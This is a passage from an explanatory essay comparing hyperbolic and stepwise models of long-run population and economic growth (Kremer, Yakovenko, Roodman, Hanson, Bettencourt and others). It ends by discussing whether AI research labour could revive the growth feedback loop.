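This is von Foerster's curve with an exponent of exactly 1, and it reaches infinity at a finite date. Growth in the model accelerates only because ideas make it possible to feed more people, who then have more ideas, and not because anyone gets cleverer.

#### What Kremer's tests found

Kremer first compared the growth rate of population with its size, using estimates that go back a million years. As his model predicts, the two rose roughly in proportion for most of history. The relationship broke down in the second half of the twentieth century, when population kept rising but its growth rate fell.

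Kremer also used a natural experiment. When the last ice age ended, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If more people produce more ideas, larger regions should have advanced further by the time Europeans reconnected them. Kremer found that they had. Around 1500, the Old World had the most advanced technology and the densest population. The Americas came next, with farming and cities, followed by Australia, whose people lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmania had simpler tools than the mainland, and the people of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier.

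This test is valuable because it doesn't depend on guesses about Stone Age growth rates. But there are only five regions, and they differed in more than size. The Old World also had more plants and animals suitable for farming, which could explain much of its lead. The order of the regions supports the claim that large connected populations innovate faster, but not the claim that the growth rate rises in exact proportion to population.

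Kremer knew that the Malthusian assumption no longer held. In a fuller version of his model, families have fewer children once they become rich enough, so technology can keep improving while population growth slows. Sandberg reports a similar argument by Francis Heylighen, who studies complex systems. Heylighen interprets the slowdown of the 1970s as a shift to having fewer children and investing more in each, which makes technology more important to further growth than population size. On either account, hyperbolic population growth ended because more output no longer leads to more people, so its end is not evidence that more researchers have stopped producing more ideas.

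### Other curves and other dates

Several later models fit a curve to history and arrive at different dates, or at none.

In 2001, Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette concluded that population, economic output and share prices were all compatible with curves that reach infinity in 2052, give or take ten years. They interpreted this date as an abrupt change of regime, not as a time when the quantities would actually become infinite, and thought the peak in population growth around 1970 suggested that the transition had already begun.

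Johansen and Sornette's results also show how poorly the data determine the blow-up date. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, reports that they fixed the date at 2030, 2040 and 2050 in turn, and found best-fit exponents for the time remaining of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. A higher exponent can offset a later date, and Yakovenko considers all three consistent with a simple hyperbola, given the scatter in the data.

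#### A refit with data up to 2023

Yakovenko, a physicist, fitted population from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found several periods with different laws:

- Until about 3000 BCE, growth was roughly exponential. Population took about 2,800 years to grow 2.7-fold.
- It then accelerated along a curve that would have become infinite in 3130.
- Around 1700, the pace of growth roughly quadrupled, which brought the blow-up date forward to 2030. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.
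- After 2000, population fell clearly below the curve.

A blow-up date that moves by 1,100 years is hard to reconcile with a single law governing all of history. Yakovenko's figures also suggest that the third period ended earlier than he says. His hyperbola gives about 8.5 billion people for the year 2000, when there were just over six billion. The gap is easy to miss because he plots the inverse of population, which makes differences between large populations look small.

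He replaces the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion in 2030, but this doesn't make the formula's predictions reliable. World population already seems to have passed that figure in 2026, though he uses World Bank data, which run slightly below the United Nations' figures. His curve is also symmetrical near the peak, so population would fall to 5.8 billion by 2062, while the United Nations expects around 10 billion by 2100.

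#### Roodman's random history

In 2020, David Roodman, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, published a model that replaces the single curve with a range of possible histories. He used estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. In the model, the growth rate depends on the size of the economy, and random shocks push output up or down. A century of favorable shocks therefore makes faster growth likely in the next, while a plague or a war can delay growth for a long time.

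Roodman fitted the equation to the data and used it to simulate many possible futures. In half of them, output became infinite by 2047. The spread of dates is at least as informative as the median, because the same law can produce very different dates. Growth in recent decades has been slower than the model predicts, which may be due to chance or a sign that the law has changed. Roodman took the infinity as evidence that the world economy may be less stable than steady exponential growth suggests, and could collapse as well as explode, rather than as a literal forecast.

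#### Hanson's exponential modes

Hanson showed in 2000 that the same history, two million years of world output, can be fitted with a sequence of exponential "growth modes" instead of a hyperbola. The economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. When a faster mode takes over from a slower one, the combined curve bends upwards, and a few such bends can look like a hyperbola.

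Each mode multiplied output by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. Hanson thought this weakly suggested that a new mode might appear within a century, with a doubling time of days. The evidence is weak because three modes give only two transitions to generalise from.

Growth never becomes infinite within a single mode, but it would become infinite in a finite time if the pattern of ever-faster modes continued forever. Suppose every mode lasts eight doublings, a 256-fold increase, and each is a hundred times as fast as the last. Eight industrial doublings take 120 years, and the infinitely many modes after that would together take less than 15 months. Hanson's account avoids this infinity only if the sequence of modes eventually ends or stops accelerating.

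#### Cities that have to keep innovating

Luís Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and colleagues found a similar problem in data on cities in 2007. Wages, patents and other measures of economic activity rose faster than population, typically as its power of about 1.15. By that figure, people in a city twice as large each produce about 11% more. If a city uses the extra output to grow, its population follows

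dN/dt = aN^1.15 − bN

where the second term is the cost of maintaining the people already there. Once the first term is larger, the equation has a blow-up date. A real city would run short of resources first and then stagnate or collapse. Bettencourt and colleagues argued that it can escape only through a major innovation that changes the constants and starts a new cycle of growth.

The escape is temporary, and the next crisis comes sooner in a larger city, so innovations must come faster and faster to keep postponing it. With an exponent of 1.15, a tenfold larger population shortens the time to the crisis by about 29%. If the first cycle lasted 50 years and every cycle multiplied the population by ten, the second would last 35 years, and infinitely many cycles would fit into about 171 years.

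The argument is weakest where it uses comparisons between cities to predict their growth. New York may produce more per person than a small town because it attracts highly paid industries, so a small town that grew to New York's size might not have the same output per person.

| Model | What grows | When it becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | population | November 2026 |
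| Yakovenko, before 1700 | population | 3130 |
| Yakovenko, after 1700 | population | 2030 |
| Johansen and Sornette | population, output and share prices | 2052, give or take ten years |
| Roodman | world output | 2047 in the median simulation |
| Hanson | world output | never, within any one mode |
| Bettencourt and colleagues | a city's population | a new date after each major innovation |

### How much the old data can show

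The world's population in the year 1 can only be estimated, and the estimates have changed since 1960. Von Foerster's formula gives 95 million people for the year 1 and 126 million for the year 500. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues put the population of the Roman period at around 200 million and find that it stayed nearly constant for over 500 years, without the smooth acceleration in the formula.

Estimates of early output are even less certain. For most of history, they come largely from multiplying population by a guess at income per person, usually close to subsistence. Hyperbolic growth in ancient output therefore does not independently confirm hyperbolic growth in ancient population.

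Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, centred a 2020 critique on these doubts. He argued that the figures for early periods are too unreliable to show steady acceleration. We know fairly well that growth was faster after farming spread than before it, and much faster again after the Industrial Revolution. Between those changes, he saw no clear evidence that the growth rate kept climbing in proportion to the size of the economy. Growth could just as well have risen in a few separate jumps, each with its own causes.

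Birchenall's example supports Garfinkel's view. According to Nautilus, he calculated that someone in 200 BCE who extrapolated the trends of the Neolithic, the age of the first farmers, would have expected the population to reach today's level by the year 1000.

One possible reply is that random shocks like Roodman's could produce both long pauses and sudden jumps around an underlying hyperbola. A single feedback loop would also explain why the changes all went in the same direction, which would be a coincidence if they had separate causes. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, since large enough shocks could reconcile a hyperbola with almost any history. The dispute also affects forecasts, because we should expect further acceleration if growth accelerates smoothly with size, but would need a specific reason to expect it if past growth came in jumps.

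#### Choosing the milestones

Some writers avoid the problem of measuring population or output by listing important events and looking at how the gaps between them shrink. In 2002, the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis combined more than a dozen such lists, which ran from the Big Bang to modern technology, into 28 milestones. The gaps became much shorter towards the present.

The gaps between milestones in a list of major historical events would probably shrink toward the present even if nothing had accelerated. People know more about recent events and divide them into more separate entries. A list might contain one entry for the origin of multicellular life and three for the transistor, the computer and the internet. If someone picks one event from about a billion years ago, one from a hundred million years ago, one from ten million, and so on, each gap is a tenth as long as the previous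 one. The series then converges on the date when the list was written, so a list made the same way in 1500 would have shown a singularity in 1500.

Modis fitted an S-shaped curve to his milestones, on which the rate of change peaked around the end of the twentieth century and would then decline. Kurzweil used the same milestones as evidence that change would keep accelerating. These opposite forecasts are based on patterns that match for nearly all of the past.

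### Could AI restore the broken loop?

In Kremer's model, people have ideas, ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people. The last link in this loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. In "1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled" (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander suggests that AI could replace that link. If companies can buy machines that do research, more money again means more researchers, whatever happens to birth rates. Alexander labelled the essay "very speculative" and credited most of the good ideas in it to Paul Christiano.

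AI could plausibly restore this link, but the new loop would not have the same strength as the old one. In the slower of the earlier examples from Jones's equation (λ = 0.6, β = 0.9), AI software has a feedback exponent of only 0.7, because doubling its efficiency on a fixed stock of chips doubles the amount of AI labour. In the version of Kremer's model with α = 1/3, doubling technology quadruples the population. The same values of λ and β then give an exponent of 1.3, so growth becomes infinite at a finite date.

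So even if Kremer is right about the past, we can't infer that better software alone would produce explosive growth. AI labour would respond as strongly as population once did if companies also doubled their stock of chips each time efficiency doubled, because twice as many chips, each doing twice as much research, would again give four times the labour. Whether this happens depends on investors, chip factories and other bottlenecks in research, none of which appears in the population data.

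Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues use population as a model for AI in a different way, taking the avoided doomsday as an encouraging sign that general constraints will also prevent runaway growth in AI. The analogy is weak because they compare the shapes of curves without showing that the same causes would act on population and AI. Population growth slowed largely because parents wanted smaller families. Software has no obvious equivalent, since a company that earns more from AI has a reason to buy more of it.

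In Tiroler Tageszeitung, Birchenall warns against treating present rates of progress in AI as the beginning of endless acceleration, just as he warns against projecting today's falling birth rates far into the future. He argues that the conditions behind a trend can change. But they can change in either direction, and people who extrapolated the slow growth of the farming era would have failed to predict the Industrial Revolution.

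If AI does restore the feedback loop, the loop will run much faster than it did in Kremer's data. A child takes more than twenty years to become a researcher, while a company can copy a trained AI model as soon as it has a spare computer. Making chips would then be the slowest step.
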